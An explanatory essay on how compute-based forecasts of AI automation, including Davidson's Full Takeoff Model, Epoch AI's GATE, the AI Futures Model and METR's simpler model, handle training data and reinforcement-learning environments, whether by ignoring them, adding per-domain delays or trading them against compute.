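# Data and environment costs in compute-based forecasts of AI automation: ignored, added as delays, or traded against compute

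## How compute-based forecasts date full automation

Compute-based forecasters predict when artificial intelligence will be able to do human work by estimating how much computation it takes to train a system that can do the work, and when developers will be able to pay for it. Training is the stage at which an AI model learns, by adjusting its internal numbers over many examples or attempts. Researchers measure its size in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that a chip carries out. The method is attractive because there are past figures for chip prices and training budgets to extrapolate from, while nobody has a comparable series for progress towards doing a job such as accounting.

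Besides compute, training uses data and, increasingly, environments, which are settings where models attempt tasks and receive a score. A forecaster has to decide how to handle these inputs, and that decision only makes sense in light of how compute-based forecasts work.

Much of that method comes from the Full Takeoff Model, which Tom Davidson presented in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving). The model extends Ajeya Cotra's earlier biological anchors framework, which used comparisons with brains and evolution to estimate how much compute human-level AI would need. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduces a website where anyone can adjust the model's parameters and see how the forecast changes.

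### Effective compute

A training run in 2025 gets more out of each operation than a run in 2020 did, because the algorithms are better. Counting raw FLOP would miss this, so Davidson counts effective compute, the physical compute of a run multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. For the largest training run at any given time:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on FLOP

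"Software" here means only the number of FLOP that a developer with 2020 algorithms would have needed to match one FLOP today. If algorithms have become ten times as efficient since 2020, a run of 1e25 physical FLOP counts as 1e26 effective FLOP. Better chips and bigger budgets also multiply effective FLOP.

Since the three terms multiply, their growth rates add. Davidson's longer *Takeoff speeds report* illustrates this with made-up numbers: spending grows at 30% a year, FLOP per dollar at 40% and software at 40%, for a total of 110%. These are continuous rates, so effective compute roughly triples every year, which is just under half an order of magnitude (OOM), where one OOM is a factor of ten. The method divides the distance between two systems in OOMs by the growth in OOMs per year. If a weak system needs 1e30 effective FLOP and a much stronger one needs 1e36, the 6 OOMs between them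 take about 13 years.

Davidson's method makes the strong assumption that some amount of compute, perhaps an enormous amount, would have been enough to train AI for every cognitive task with 2020 algorithms, if experts had a few years to experiment with it. Algorithmic progress then only reduces the compute required. Anyone who thinks full automation requires a new idea that no amount of scale could replace will reject this assumption.

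### From compute to a share of tasks

Effective compute describes training runs. To predict from it which work AI can do, Davidson needs a list of tasks and the effective compute required to automate each one.

The items are cognitive tasks, meaning any part of a job that a person could do remotely or that the human brain does. They include nearly all office work, but also much of a plumber's job, such as looking at the leak, choosing a plan and deciding second by second what the hands should do. Only the purely physical part is excluded. Each task is weighted by the share of all 2020 earnings that people earned while doing it. Suppose an economy has two workers, one who earns $60,000 and spends a quarter of the time building spreadsheets, and one who earns $40,000 and never builds any. Building spreadsheets then has a weight of 15%, because it earns $15,000 of the total $100,000. So "20%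 of cognitive tasks" means tasks that earned 20% of pay, regardless of how many tasks that is. A known weakness is that the weights stay at their 2020 values even though new tasks keep appearing.

Every task then gets a threshold, the effective training compute at which the model treats AI as able to do it. The *Takeoff speeds report* uses the roboticist Hans Moravec's picture of human abilities as a landscape and AI as a rising tide that floods the low ground first and the peaks last. In the report's version, each patch of land is a task, with an area proportional to what the task earned, and the water level is the effective compute of the largest training run.

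In Davidson's best-guess scenario for Open Philanthropy, AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks at 1e32 effective FLOP and all of them at 1e36. The upper figure is based on Cotra's framework, which gave a median of 1e35 for AI that transforms the economy. Davidson added one order of magnitude because doing every cognitive task is harder than that. For the tasks in between, Davidson extrapolates by a method he calls "pretty hacky". The 20% starting point is also somewhat arbitrary. A 5% share could come entirely from one lucky success, such as automated driving, while at 50% the economy might already be unrecognisable.

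In Davidson's model, AI can perform a task once there is one working copy, but automating the task also requires enough computing power to run as many copies as it takes to replace everyone who does it now. Davidson finds that the compute for running copies rarely holds automation up, so the date of automation depends mostly on when the training threshold is met.

### What "readily" requires

Davidson's milestones all refer to tasks that AI can "readily" perform. AI can readily perform a task if organisations would find it profitable to do the engineering and rearrange their workflows so that AI performs it in practice, and if they could finish those changes within one year of making them a priority. A system that can write a good presentation only from a plan that somebody has laboriously put into a special format may not meet this definition.

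The full-automation date is the first year in which AI could readily do every cognitive task, whether or not anyone has deployed it. The date stays the same if a hospital refuses to use a capable system or a regulator forbids it.

The one-year allowance covers fitting a trained system into a workplace, but it does not obviously cover the earlier work of gathering data to train that system. For example, bookkeeping still counts as readily doable if the software needs eight months of integration, but integration can't begin until someone has collected the examples a model needs to learn bookkeeping.

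### The effective FLOP gap

The effective FLOP gap is the ratio of the effective compute needed for 100% of cognitive tasks (1e36 FLOP) to that needed for 20% (1e32 FLOP). Davidson's best guess is 4 orders of magnitude, a factor of 10,000, but he finds anything from 1 to 8 plausible. The wider the gap, the longer the period in which AI has automated many tasks but not all of them.

The evidence for the size of the gap between the compute needed to automate 20% of tasks and that needed to automate all of them is a collection of analogies that disagree. Some of the evidence only sets an upper limit. The largest training run when Davidson wrote had used about 3e24 FLOP, and Davidson judged that even a run 300 times larger, or about 1e27 FLOP, would not be enough for 20% of tasks. If automating all tasks takes 1e36 FLOP, the gap must be less than 9 orders of magnitude.

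GPT-3 took roughly 300 times as much effective compute to train as its predecessor, GPT-2. Based on the feel of the two systems, Davidson guessed that a couple more jumps of that size, or around 5 orders of magnitude (OOMs), would take AI from doing a fifth of tasks to doing all of them. Extrapolations of test scores support a similar figure. In one set of benchmarks, the first looked likely to be solved with about 4 OOMs less compute than the last, and the gap for jobs is probably wider because jobs vary more than benchmarks do.

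Human brain sizes suggest a much smaller gap. Among humans, a brain that is 10% bigger is associated with about 5 extra IQ points. Extrapolating to a brain ten times bigger, which Davidson calls heroic, gives a gain of about 120 points, more than enough to separate someone who can do few jobs from someone who can do nearly any. A model ten times bigger might need 100 times the training compute, so the gap would be 2 OOMs. But this argument overlooks how uneven machines' abilities are. A pocket calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which a person with an IQ of 45 cannot do mentally. AI that is far below humans overall may still take over many tasks early, which would widen the gap.

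If automating some steps of a task is hardly worthwhile until AI can do nearly all of them, AI will reach 20% automation late and 100% soon after. The definition of "readily" strengthens this effect because it excludes partial automation that would need years of reorganisation. The gap between 20% and 100% could instead be wider if some tasks need training in which the model works for weeks before getting feedback. Such training could require 5 OOMs more compute than training with feedback every few seconds.

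Four OOMs is a reasonable compromise between these, but it is a judgement rather than a measurement. The *Takeoff speeds report* says some tasks should need less compute than others partly because they have far more demonstrations and human feedback available. Part of the spread between thresholds may therefore reflect differences in available data, so a forecaster who adds a separate data term to Davidson's thresholds risks counting the same obstacle twice.

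### How the model moves forward in time

The thresholds say where the tide must get to. The rest of the Full Takeoff Model works out how fast it rises, and the rise speeds up as it goes, because AI that can do research tasks helps to produce better AI. Each step of the simulation runs as follows:

1. Multiply software, FLOP per dollar and dollars to get the effective compute of the largest training run.
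2. Compare the result with the thresholds to find which tasks AI can now do, and check that there is enough compute to run the copies.
3. Combine human labour, AI labour and equipment to get the year's output of software research, hardware research, and goods and services.
4. Use the research to raise software and FLOP per dollar, use the larger economy to raise spending on training, and start again.

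Davidson estimates from past data that each doubling of cumulative hardware research yields about 5 doublings of FLOP per dollar, and each doubling of cumulative software research yields about 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency. Davidson also assumes that spending starts growing faster once AI automates enough tasks for investors to recognize its value.

Step 3 is where partial automation has its effect. In the simplest version in the *Takeoff speeds report*, if AI does a fraction *f* of the tasks in software research, the research input is

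I = L^(1−f) × C^f

where *L* is the number of human researchers and *C* is the effective compute that runs AI researchers. With *f* at zero this is just the human workforce, and with *f* at one it is just the compute. In between, the growth of compute counts in proportion to *f*. If *C* grows at 100% a year and AI does a quarter of the tasks, AI adds 25 percentage points to the growth of research input, about as much as Davidson expects from hiring and spending on people.

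AI raises output by less in the full model. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives three production functions, one for each kind of output in step 3. All three are CES functions, which combine inputs with a constant elasticity of substitution, σ, that measures how readily one input replaces another while output stays the same. An extra unit of one input hardly makes up for a missing unit of the other when σ is near 0, but does so easily when σ is above 1. Davidson's best guess for how tasks combine corresponds to a σ of about two thirds, so the tasks that AI cannot yet do become a bottleneck. For example, if AI takes over half of all tasks, people move to the other half and do twice as much of it, which doubles output. Unlimited AI labour on the automated half can then raise output at most another fourfold, to eight times the original level.

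### Data and environments

The steps above leave out what the model learns from. For example, a developer might want AI to do a junior investment banker's task of building a financial model in Excel, a workbook that projects a company's revenue, costs and debt to estimate what the company is worth. The developer can supply data, such as textbooks, finished workbooks and recordings of a banker's screen, or build an environment, which is a simulated or real setting with tasks and a way of scoring attempts. Here, the environment might contain a working copy of Excel, a folder of company accounts, an instruction from an imaginary boss, and checks on the result, such as whether the balance sheet balances and whether the growth assumptions are defensible. In reinforcement learning, the AI tries the task many times, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores.

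Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes three things that "more data" can mean in this example. Data quantity is more data of a kind the developer already has, such as another hundred thousand finished workbooks. Data quality is better examples of skills the collection already shows, such as workbooks by the best bankers instead of average ones, or the same collection with the sloppy ones removed. Data coverage is data on skills the collection does not show at all. Financial modelling is one of Forethought's own examples of data coverage. A dataset may contain plenty of finished models but nothing on how anyone built them, such as which cell came first, what the banker checked, and where the first attempt went wrong. Under the name Project Mercury, OpenAI has reportedly paid people who used to work at investment banks to make such workbooks,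 so that its AI can learn from their example.

The same split applies to environments. A developer with a thousand programming environments can add a thousand more of the same difficulty, add harder ones, or build its first environment for insurance claims.

Coverage looks like the most troublesome of these for a forecast of full automation. Finished workbooks already exist in large numbers, and a developer can filter them centrally by technical means. Unrecorded steps are scattered across thousands of occupations, and someone has to record them. How much they must record depends on sample efficiency, meaning how little data a learner needs to acquire a skill. Human trainees need only a few months beside a colleague, while current AI needs far more data.

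Forecasters can handle the need for data and environments in three ways. They can ignore it, as the Full Takeoff Model does, so that AI can do a task as soon as effective compute passes the task's threshold. They can add a delay for each domain between the time compute passes the threshold and the time developers have the data or environments to train for the task. Or they can treat data and environments as inputs alongside compute, typically in a CES function, so that a larger training run partly makes up for having less of them.

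## Forecasts with no term for data or environments

Four well-known compute-based forecasts leave out data and environments. The oldest is Davidson's Full Takeoff Model. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) describes a successor, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, intended for economists as well as AI researchers. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario AI 2027, focuses on how AI speeds up AI research. In February 2026 METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published Thomas Kwa's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, which reduces that model from 33 parameters to 8.

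The models date different events, so their results are not four answers to one question.

| Model | What it dates | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model (2023) | AI could readily automate every cognitive task | 2043, or 2033 with lower training requirements |
| GATE (2025) | Artificial general intelligence | 2034 |
| AI Futures Model (December 2025, then early 2026) | An AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its coding AI | Daniel Kokotajlo: late 2029, then mid-2028. Eli Lifland: 2032, then mid-2030 |
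| METR's model (February 2026) | AI does more than 99% of AI research and development | 2032 |

### The Full Takeoff Model

Davidson got the 2043 date by running the model 10,000 times, drawing new values for the uncertain parameters each time. A tenth of the runs reached full automation before 2030, and a fifth had not reached it by 2070. Davidson then repeated the exercise for readers who think AI is easier to train, with a median requirement of about 1e31 effective FLOP instead of 1e36, and the median date came forward to 2033.

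Both dates are results from 2023. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than Davidson assumed. According to the AI Futures Project, the same model with newer figures gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

In his report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson lists data and environments among the things his model lacks. He thinks takeoff, the period between 20% and 100% automation, could be slower than the model predicts if data takes a long time to increase, or faster if it increases quickly. As with compute, investors can pay for more data and AI can help produce it. But the amount of high-quality data, unlike compute, "isn't already doubling every 1-3 years". Davidson's own estimate of takeoff is about 30% longer than the model's, partly to allow for work such as gathering data. He suggests that a fuller framework might have a "FLOP-data gap" that developers could cross with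 more compute or more data.

### GATE

GATE puts the core of the Full Takeoff Model inside a model of the whole economy. Investment produces effective compute, which automates tasks and so raises economic output, and some of that output is reinvested in AI. An imaginary planner decides how much to save and where to invest the savings, aiming to maximize people's consumption over time. The planner can buy chips and chip factories, fund hardware or software research, or invest in ordinary capital, but the model has no option to spend on data.

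In GATE, the price of one effective FLOP per year is

1 / (H × S)

where *H* is the number of FLOP per year that a dollar of hardware provides and *S* is the number of effective FLOP that each physical FLOP is worth. Research raises both until they approach physical limits. Better software improves every chip already in use, while better hardware improves only new ones. The planner also pays more per chip when expanding quickly, because the supply chain can't grow overnight.

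The size of the largest training run mostly determines which tasks AI can do. But a developer can make up for a smaller run by letting the finished model compute for longer on each task, for example by generating many answers and choosing the best. Epoch AI writes the combined capability as

C × ι^(1/m)

where *C* is the largest training run, ι is the multiple of computing used per task, and *m* is between about 1 and 2. If *m* is 2, a model from a run of 1e30 FLOP that computes 100 times longer on a task counts as one from a run of 1e31. GATE therefore has a term for replacing training compute with compute at the time of use, up to a limit, but no term for replacing data with either.

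Epoch AI lists data availability and quality among the significant limitations of *GATE*. If data turns out to be scarce, omitting it would make GATE's dates too early. Epoch AI defends its approach by arguing that few things predict AI progress as well as compute adjusted for better software. But the evidence for this comes from years in which developers kept adding data along with compute, so it doesn't show how well compute predicts progress when data falls behind.

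In its guide to the online version of GATE, Epoch AI describes the results as conditional forecasts, which assume that only compute and better algorithms improve AI, and says it trusts their general patterns more than their numbers. The AI Futures Project reports the 2034 date for GATE's median parameters. Epoch AI does not offer the model's output as its own forecast.

Two outside reviews of GATE that Epoch AI published do not mention that the model leaves out data. In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objects mainly that GATE in effect ignores AI that does research faster or better than people. The economist Ben Golub, writing for Epoch AI, worries most that GATE treats the degree to which people and AI complement each other as fixed, when it will probably change as AI improves. It would be a mistake to read much into the fact that neither reviewer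 mentions data.

Greenblatt spent about three hours on the paper and skimmed parts of it, and Golub read it as an economist. The reviews suggest that both had disagreements with GATE that seemed more pressing.

### The AI Futures Model and METR's simpler version

The AI Futures Project designed its model to predict how AI will automate its own development. The main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The inputs include compute for training and experiments, and the number of human researchers. The forecasters estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs by extrapolating METR's measurements of time horizon. An AI's time horizon is the length of programming task, in hours of skilled human work, that it can complete at a given success rate. Later stages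 of the model add research taste, or skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. A further step, which the AI Futures Project calls very rough, translates ability in AI research into ability at cognitive work in general.

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks about a year and a half earlier, largely because time horizons were growing faster than they had assumed. Both had estimated a doubling time of 5.5 months, which they shortened to 4 and 4.5 months. A later 2026 update from the project shortened the timelines slightly again. It also added two other ways to set the threshold for the Automated Coder, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies and the other on those companies' revenue.

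This model has no variable for data, but Lifland explains that it implicitly treats progress in data as proportional to progress in algorithms. He thinks that in practice data could hold AI back more or less than that. He guesses that modelling data would lengthen timelines a bit, at least where developers can't fully rely on synthetic (AI-generated) data. This was one of two main reasons why, in December 2025, he moved his median for the Automated Coder from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032. The other was the chance of unknown mistakes in the model, and he did not say how much of the delay came from each.

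Kwa's version for METR has fewer steps. Software efficiency, *S*, grows at the rate

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

where *L* is human labour, *C* is compute and *f* is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ determine how much extra labour and compute help, and β determines how much harder progress gets as software improves. As in Davidson's model, people move to the tasks that AI can't do, so once AI does 99% of the tasks, there is 100 times as much human labour for each of the others. The share *f* rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute, *C* × *S*, grows. Better software therefore automates more research, which produces better software.

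Kwa makes several deliberately cautious assumptions, such as never letting *f* reach 100%, but the note has no variable for training data or environments and does not discuss them. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or someone deliberately slows it. He takes a wall to mean slower growth in compute and labour, no new architectures, and AI companies running out of useful new things to spend money on. A shortage of good environments could be one cause of the last of these, but METR's model gives no way to estimate how likely that is.

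### What leaving data out assumes

Forecasters who leave out data and environments are assuming that the supply of both keeps up with compute, at negligible cost. For AI to do a task as soon as effective compute passes the threshold, the developer must already have the data and environments the task requires. They must also be nearly free, because the training budget in the forecasting model covers only FLOP.

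The strength of this assumption depends on how much more data a larger training run needs. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, effective compute grows by 4 OOMs during a takeoff of about five years. If, for illustration, the need for data grows with the square root of effective compute, the developer would need 100 times as much data at the end as at the start, or about 2.5 times as much each year. If high-quality data isn't even doubling every one to three years, the supply won't grow that fast without a deliberate effort.

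The assumption is easiest to accept for programming. One reviewer of Davidson's work notes in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* that developers can generate unlimited training data for code, because a computer can sometimes check whether the code is correct. There is no comparable way to check whether a social worker judged a family's situation well. Leaving out data should therefore distort forecasts of the Automated Coder less than forecasts of full automation. This makes the omission more defensible for the AI Futures Project and METR than for Davidson and Epoch AI, at least until the AI Futures Project extends its forecast from AI research to all cognitive work.

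### Data inside measured algorithmic progress

A model with no data term can still reflect data through its other parameters, most importantly the rate of algorithmic progress.

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress as whatever improvement remains after they account for compute. They compare the FLOP needed to reach a certain score in one year with the FLOP needed a few years later. Epoch AI cites studies in which this requirement halved every 9 to 16 months. But if later developers also had better data, the resulting savings can be counted as algorithmic progress.

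There is a good argument that this accounts for much of recent progress. Qwen3, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has nearly the same architecture as Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, but performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from web pages, while Qwen3 also learned from vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions. Qwen3's dataset was also bigger and took more compute to process, so the kind of data may not explain the whole difference. Still, AI companies now pay people with doctorates and medical degrees to write questions and worked answers, and have copies of popular websites made for their models to practise on. The measurements very likely reflect at least some of this work.

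The main evidence on the other side comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who looked for specific algorithmic changes that could explain an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency over 11 years. The changes they found together account for 6,930-fold. The remaining factor of about three doesn't reliably measure the contribution of data and everything else, because the estimate concerns how well models predict text, and better data probably makes more difference to how well they do useful tasks. A member of Gundlach's team has also said that they don't attribute the remainder to data.

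The team also found that many of the gains depend on scale. Davidson's reviewer makes a similar point about the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, saying that its advantage over an older design grows with the size of the training run. If so, the gains can't be expressed as a single multiplier and divided between algorithms and data. A more direct test would train a 2022 architecture and a 2025 architecture with equal compute, each on data from both years. No one has yet done this at a large enough scale, so any estimate of data's share is a guess.

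The guess about data's share of progress matters a lot for Kwa's model, which starts with software efficiency growing fivefold a year in January 2026. If data is responsible for half of that growth, measured in orders of magnitude, better algorithms alone would raise efficiency only about 2.2-fold a year, and the rest would depend on developers finding or buying better data every year. Davidson's model assumes slower progress. Most measurements available in 2023 showed algorithms doubling in efficiency every one to two years, but Davidson assumed 2.5 years, to be conservative about AI that can do everything. He estimates that a less conservative rate would bring full automation forward by two to five years. This caution may already account for the part of past progress that came from data, in which case that part is not a reason to push his date back.

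Counting data as software also affects how fast forecast progress accelerates. In all four models, research improves software, and AI speeds up the research. But if some of the improvement comes from experts writing examples, ten times as many AI researchers won't produce that part ten times sooner unless AI can replace the experts as well. A model could get today's rate of progress right and still overestimate how much it speeds up later.

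### Data inside thresholds and trends

Forecasters also make assumptions about data when they base thresholds on existing models. Davidson's guess of around 5 orders of magnitude for the effective FLOP gap relied on two more jumps like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3. But GPT-3 was also trained on far more text than GPT-2, so the guess also depends on two more jumps in data.

The same is true of METR's time horizons. Developers trained the recent models in that trend on growing collections of programming environments, so extending the trend assumes that those collections keep growing. Kokotajlo suspects that the trend steepened after 2024 because companies rapidly scaled up reinforcement learning, which they can't keep doing at the same pace once it takes up most of their training compute. Setting the threshold by programmers' speed or company revenue has the same problem, since both depend on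 models that learned from the same growing supply of environments.

Leaving data out can make a forecast too early or too late, depending on how the supply of data changes. If data keeps growing as it did while researchers were measuring the trend, the forecast already allows for it, and a separate penalty would count it twice. The forecast will be too early if data becomes harder to get, for example because the remaining tasks belong to occupations where nobody records how the work is done. It will be too late if the supply starts growing faster. AI companies already look for valuable skills their models lack, build environments for those skills and add them to the next training run. They could do this for many more occupations if investors paid for it, and AI is starting to help build the environments.

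Kokotajlo names data efficiency as one of the two most plausible limitations of current AI, and wouldn't be surprised if it were still far from the human level. But he thinks that scaled-up versions of current systems, trained on a far more diverse range of environments, could automate nearly all AI research anyway. That forecast depends on those environments existing, although the model has no term for them.

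Davidson's results give a rough idea of how large the error is. Lowering the training requirement by 5 OOMs brought the median date forward by about ten years, or two years per OOM. If a lack of data had the same effect as raising every threshold tenfold, it would delay the median by about two years. This is modest next to some other uncertainties. Kwa points out that a single parameter in the AI Futures Model, which controls whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, can move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

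### Kannegieter's objection

Trent Kannegieter thinks the delay could be much more serious. In a late 2023 review of Davidson's report, he pointed out that the formula for effective compute leaves out the quality of datasets and developers' continued access to them, and argued that either could fall below its current level.

Kannegieter worried that AI-generated text would fill the internet and degrade the data for later models. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues had found that models trained on other models' output gradually lose the rarer parts of the original data. Kannegieter compared this to taking a photograph of a photograph, over and over. Paying people for fresh data might not help, because by one estimate a third or more of the workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, were using language models to do the work.

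Kannegieter also worried about access to data. Courts might rule against training on copyrighted books, publishers such as the *New York Times* were already withdrawing their content, and organised professions might refuse to let developers use their work. He took this last possibility most seriously in healthcare, which makes up about 18% of the American economy and has a powerful doctors' association. He concluded that such obstacles could delay automation by years or leave some sectors practically immune to it, but he did not estimate the delay from data.

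Davidson agreed with the direction of the argument but replied that synthetic data might end up better than random internet text. Kannegieter answered that each synthetic example would have to be accurate about the real world, and that the data as a whole would have to preserve the mix of common and rare cases. Another respondent argued that developers already had more data and compute than they could use well, and that better algorithms would soon need less of both. Kannegieter disagreed about robotics and specialised knowledge, where he thought good data was scarce. He added that a need for a new kind of algorithm would undermine Davidson's premise that the algorithms of 2020 would have sufficed with enough compute.

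Davidson's reply has held up well on the quality of general training data. Developers have moved from unfiltered web text towards synthetic and specially written material, and models have kept improving quickly. The argument about access is harder to dismiss, because synthetic exam questions do not replace a hospital's patient records or an experienced engineer's unrecorded habits, and a larger training run does not make the hospital or the engineer more willing to share them.

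## Data and environments as a delay in each domain

A forecaster who accepts Kannegieter's point about access can keep the compute thresholds and add waiting time. If effective compute passes the threshold for task i in year T_i, and developers need another L_i years to get the data or environments for it, AI can do the task in year

T_i + L_i

and the full-automation date is the latest of these years across all tasks:

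F = max(T_i + L_i)

Four tasks with invented dates show how this works.

| Task | Compute passes threshold | Delay | AI can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 2032 | None | 2032 |
| Bookkeeping | 2033 | 3 years | 2036 |
| Handling insurance claims | 2035 | 1 year | 2036 |
| Diagnosing patients | 2036 | 4 years | 2040 |

The delays move full automation from 2036 to 2040, and the delay for diagnosis accounts for the entire shift. The delay for bookkeeping could be anywhere from zero to seven years without changing the 2040 date. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, about five years separate the tasks at the 20% mark from the hardest ones, so a delay of up to about five years in the early tasks would not postpone full automation.

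Research tasks are an exception, because AI that can do research makes every later threshold arrive sooner. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, takeoff lasts about 12 years if only human investment drives it, and about 5 years if AI contributes too. If AI companies had to wait for data on chip design, for example, that seven-year speedup would shrink, and T_i would be later for bookkeeping, claims and diagnosis.

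Uncertain delays postpone full automation by more than their average length. Suppose ten domains pass their thresholds in the final year, and each independently has a 10% chance of a five-year delay. The average delay is only six months, but there is a 65% chance that at least one domain delays full automation by five years, so a forecaster who puts the average delay into the formula will get a date that is much too early. The date for 95% of tasks might hardly change if each of those domains accounts for a small share of pay.

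### Which domains have to wait

The delay should differ by domain because developers can train AI for some kinds of work far more easily than others. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) scores occupational tasks by how feasible it is to build a reinforcement learning environment for them. Tasks score high if a computer can simulate the work and check the result. The scores apply when a developer starts from a capable pre-trained model and only has to specialise it, as AI companies do now. An index like this can help a forecaster decide which of two domains should get the longer delay, but its scores can't be converted into years.

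Three economists at MIT, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, offer a way to calculate the wait. In their model, doing a task produces data about it as a by-product. AI's productivity at the task is f × D^η, where D is the stock of data, f differs between tasks, and η is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how quickly returns to data diminish. For tasks that AI cannot yet do at all, they suggest subtracting a hurdle, C, so that AI produces nothing until

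D = (C / f)^(1/η)

If people perform the task y times a year and each performance adds one unit of data, developers who start from nothing have to wait at least D / y years. The wait is disproportionately long for harder tasks. If η is 0.5, doubling the hurdle quadruples the data required. The wait is also long for rare tasks, because y is small. For example, people investigate very few plane crashes compared with the millions of invoices they process every day.

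Data on one task can help AI automate another sooner. Farboodi and colleagues show that if chains of related tasks connect the whole economy, AI eventually automates all of it. But data may transfer easily within a core of similar sectors and only slowly to other sectors, in which case AI automates the core long before the rest.

Even so, the last tasks take a long time to automate. With a fixed stock of capital, the share of tasks that people still perform falls as a power of time. If it fell in proportion to 1/t, for instance, a share of 20% after 5 years would be 10% after 10 years and 5% after 20, and it would never reach zero. AI could do the remaining tasks, but people do them more cheaply. This still falls short of full automation in Davidson's sense, because AI can "readily" do a task only if organisations would find it profitable. The result describes the effect of data alone, however.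 When Farboodi and colleagues also let capital accumulate, growth becomes explosive.

### How a delay can change

The simplest approach adds a fixed delay for each domain, such as two years for claims handling. This is easy to understand and debate, but it assumes that developers begin work on data and environments only when compute passes the threshold, and that they will work no faster in 2035 than they do today.

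Developers could instead start early. If they begin collecting in year S_i and need G_i years, AI can do the task in year

max(T_i, S_i + G_i)

and there is no delay at all if they start soon enough. The AI researcher Will DePue, in *A Stargate for Data* (2026), proposes predicting what the models of 2030 will still be bad at and collecting the data for it now. DePue would also persuade important companies to stop deleting their records, even before anyone is ready to buy them.

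AI companies can't easily know so far ahead what data to collect. DePue acknowledges that the type they need shifts constantly, so some of what they gather early will be useless. In interviews for Epoch AI, people at AI companies and at the startups that build environments for them told Barber and Denain about a further problem with environments. A model learns nothing from a task it always fails, because no attempt scores better than another. Several interviewees wanted a model to succeed in at least 2–3% of attempts. A developer can build very hard tasks years in advance, but can't check whether their difficulty is useful for training until a model comes close to solving them.

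Some data may not exist when developers want to collect it. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) argues that for most tasks the written record contains descriptions and advice but not the steps someone took. Training on it is like teaching a machine chess from commentary instead of games. Reed thinks AI companies will get the missing data only by deploying their models across the economy, so collection couldn't start until the models were good enough to deploy. This seems too strong for ordinary jobs. Full automation only requires AI to match what people already do, and an insurer, for example, can record its claims handlers today without using any AI. Reed's argument works better for superintelligence, his actual subject, because nobody can record a person running a company better than any person ever has.

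A delay can also shrink as AI improves. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, a 2025 method that its authors have since replaced, models this. It estimates how long AI would take to get from excellent scores on a test of research engineering to doing all the programming at an AI company. It lists the remaining gaps, such as handling huge codebases or working without feedback, and estimates how many months each would take at the 2024 rate of progress. Lifland's median estimates add up to about three and a half years. The simulation then speeds up progress through those months as AI takes over more of the research. By the end, on Lifland's estimate, algorithms improve 8.5 times as fast as they would without AI's help.

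The result depends heavily on when the speed-up arrives. A bug in the code made AI's help grow too early. Halfway through an example run, research went about three times as fast as without AI, when the forecasters had intended a bit less than twice as fast. The bug moved the median date by about nine months. Most of the gaps concern ability more than data, but FutureSearch, a forecasting firm, warned that generating synthetic data as complex as large codebases could be very difficult. It allowed 11 months for AI to learn to handle such codebases, while Lifland allowed three.

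AI will speed up some parts of data collection more than others. Suppose a domain needs 4 months of recording people at work and 20 months of engineering to turn the recordings into training material. If AI makes the engineering ten times faster, the delay falls from 24 months to 6. Another tenfold speed-up in engineering would save less than two months, because the recording still takes 4 months when people work at human speed.

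Finally, the delay could grow with scale. The best-developed model of this kind concerns compute rather than data. Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase in an AI company's stock of compute adds about a year to the lead time, the time between planning a new AI model and deploying it. Renting chips takes almost no time, and buying tens of thousands takes about half a year. Building a new data centre takes one to two years, and building a new chip factory, which becomes necessary at around $300 billion of investment, takes four to five. Investors want to see what one round of spending earns before they commit to the next, so longer lead times delay each later round. On the trend Epoch AI started from, a company would have a trillion-dollar stock of compute around 2030, but longer lead times move that to about 2035.

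A forecaster could borrow this form for data:

L = L_0 + k × log10(C / C_0)

where L_0 is the delay at some starting level of effective compute C_0, and k is the number of years that each further tenfold increase adds. With k at one year, the hardest tasks in Davidson's best-guess scenario would wait four years longer than those at the 20% mark, because 4 OOMs separate them, and takeoff would last nine years instead of five. If k were four months, takeoff would lengthen by only 16 months. Epoch AI isn't sure of the figure even for compute. One passage of its analysis has eight months in place of a year, and allows that the truth could be four.

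It isn't clear whether the delay for data grows with scale. Later tasks tend to be longer and to involve more software, so their environments should take longer to build and test. But developers can reuse what they have built. Barber and Denain report that one working copy of a program such as Excel can support hundreds of tasks. Nobody has measured lead times for environments the way Epoch AI did for data centres, so any value of k for data is a guess.

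### The delays people have proposed

Davidson adds 30% for delays to the length of takeoff, the interval between 20% and 100% automation, not to the time remaining until full automation. Median takeoff in the simulations was 2.9 years, so this adds about ten months. Applying 30% to the 20 years between 2023 and 2043 would add six years.

In the report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson's ten months cover data, the time AI companies take to start using AI in their own research, and the time people take to move out of jobs that AI has automated. He doesn't say how much of the 30% is for each. The adjustment doesn't raise his median, which stays at about three years, because he also thinks a sudden jump in ability could make takeoff very short. His estimate differs from the simulations in the slow cases. The simulations gave a one-in-ten chance that takeoff would last longer than 12.5 years, while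 Davidson gives a one-in-ten chance that it would last longer than 20.

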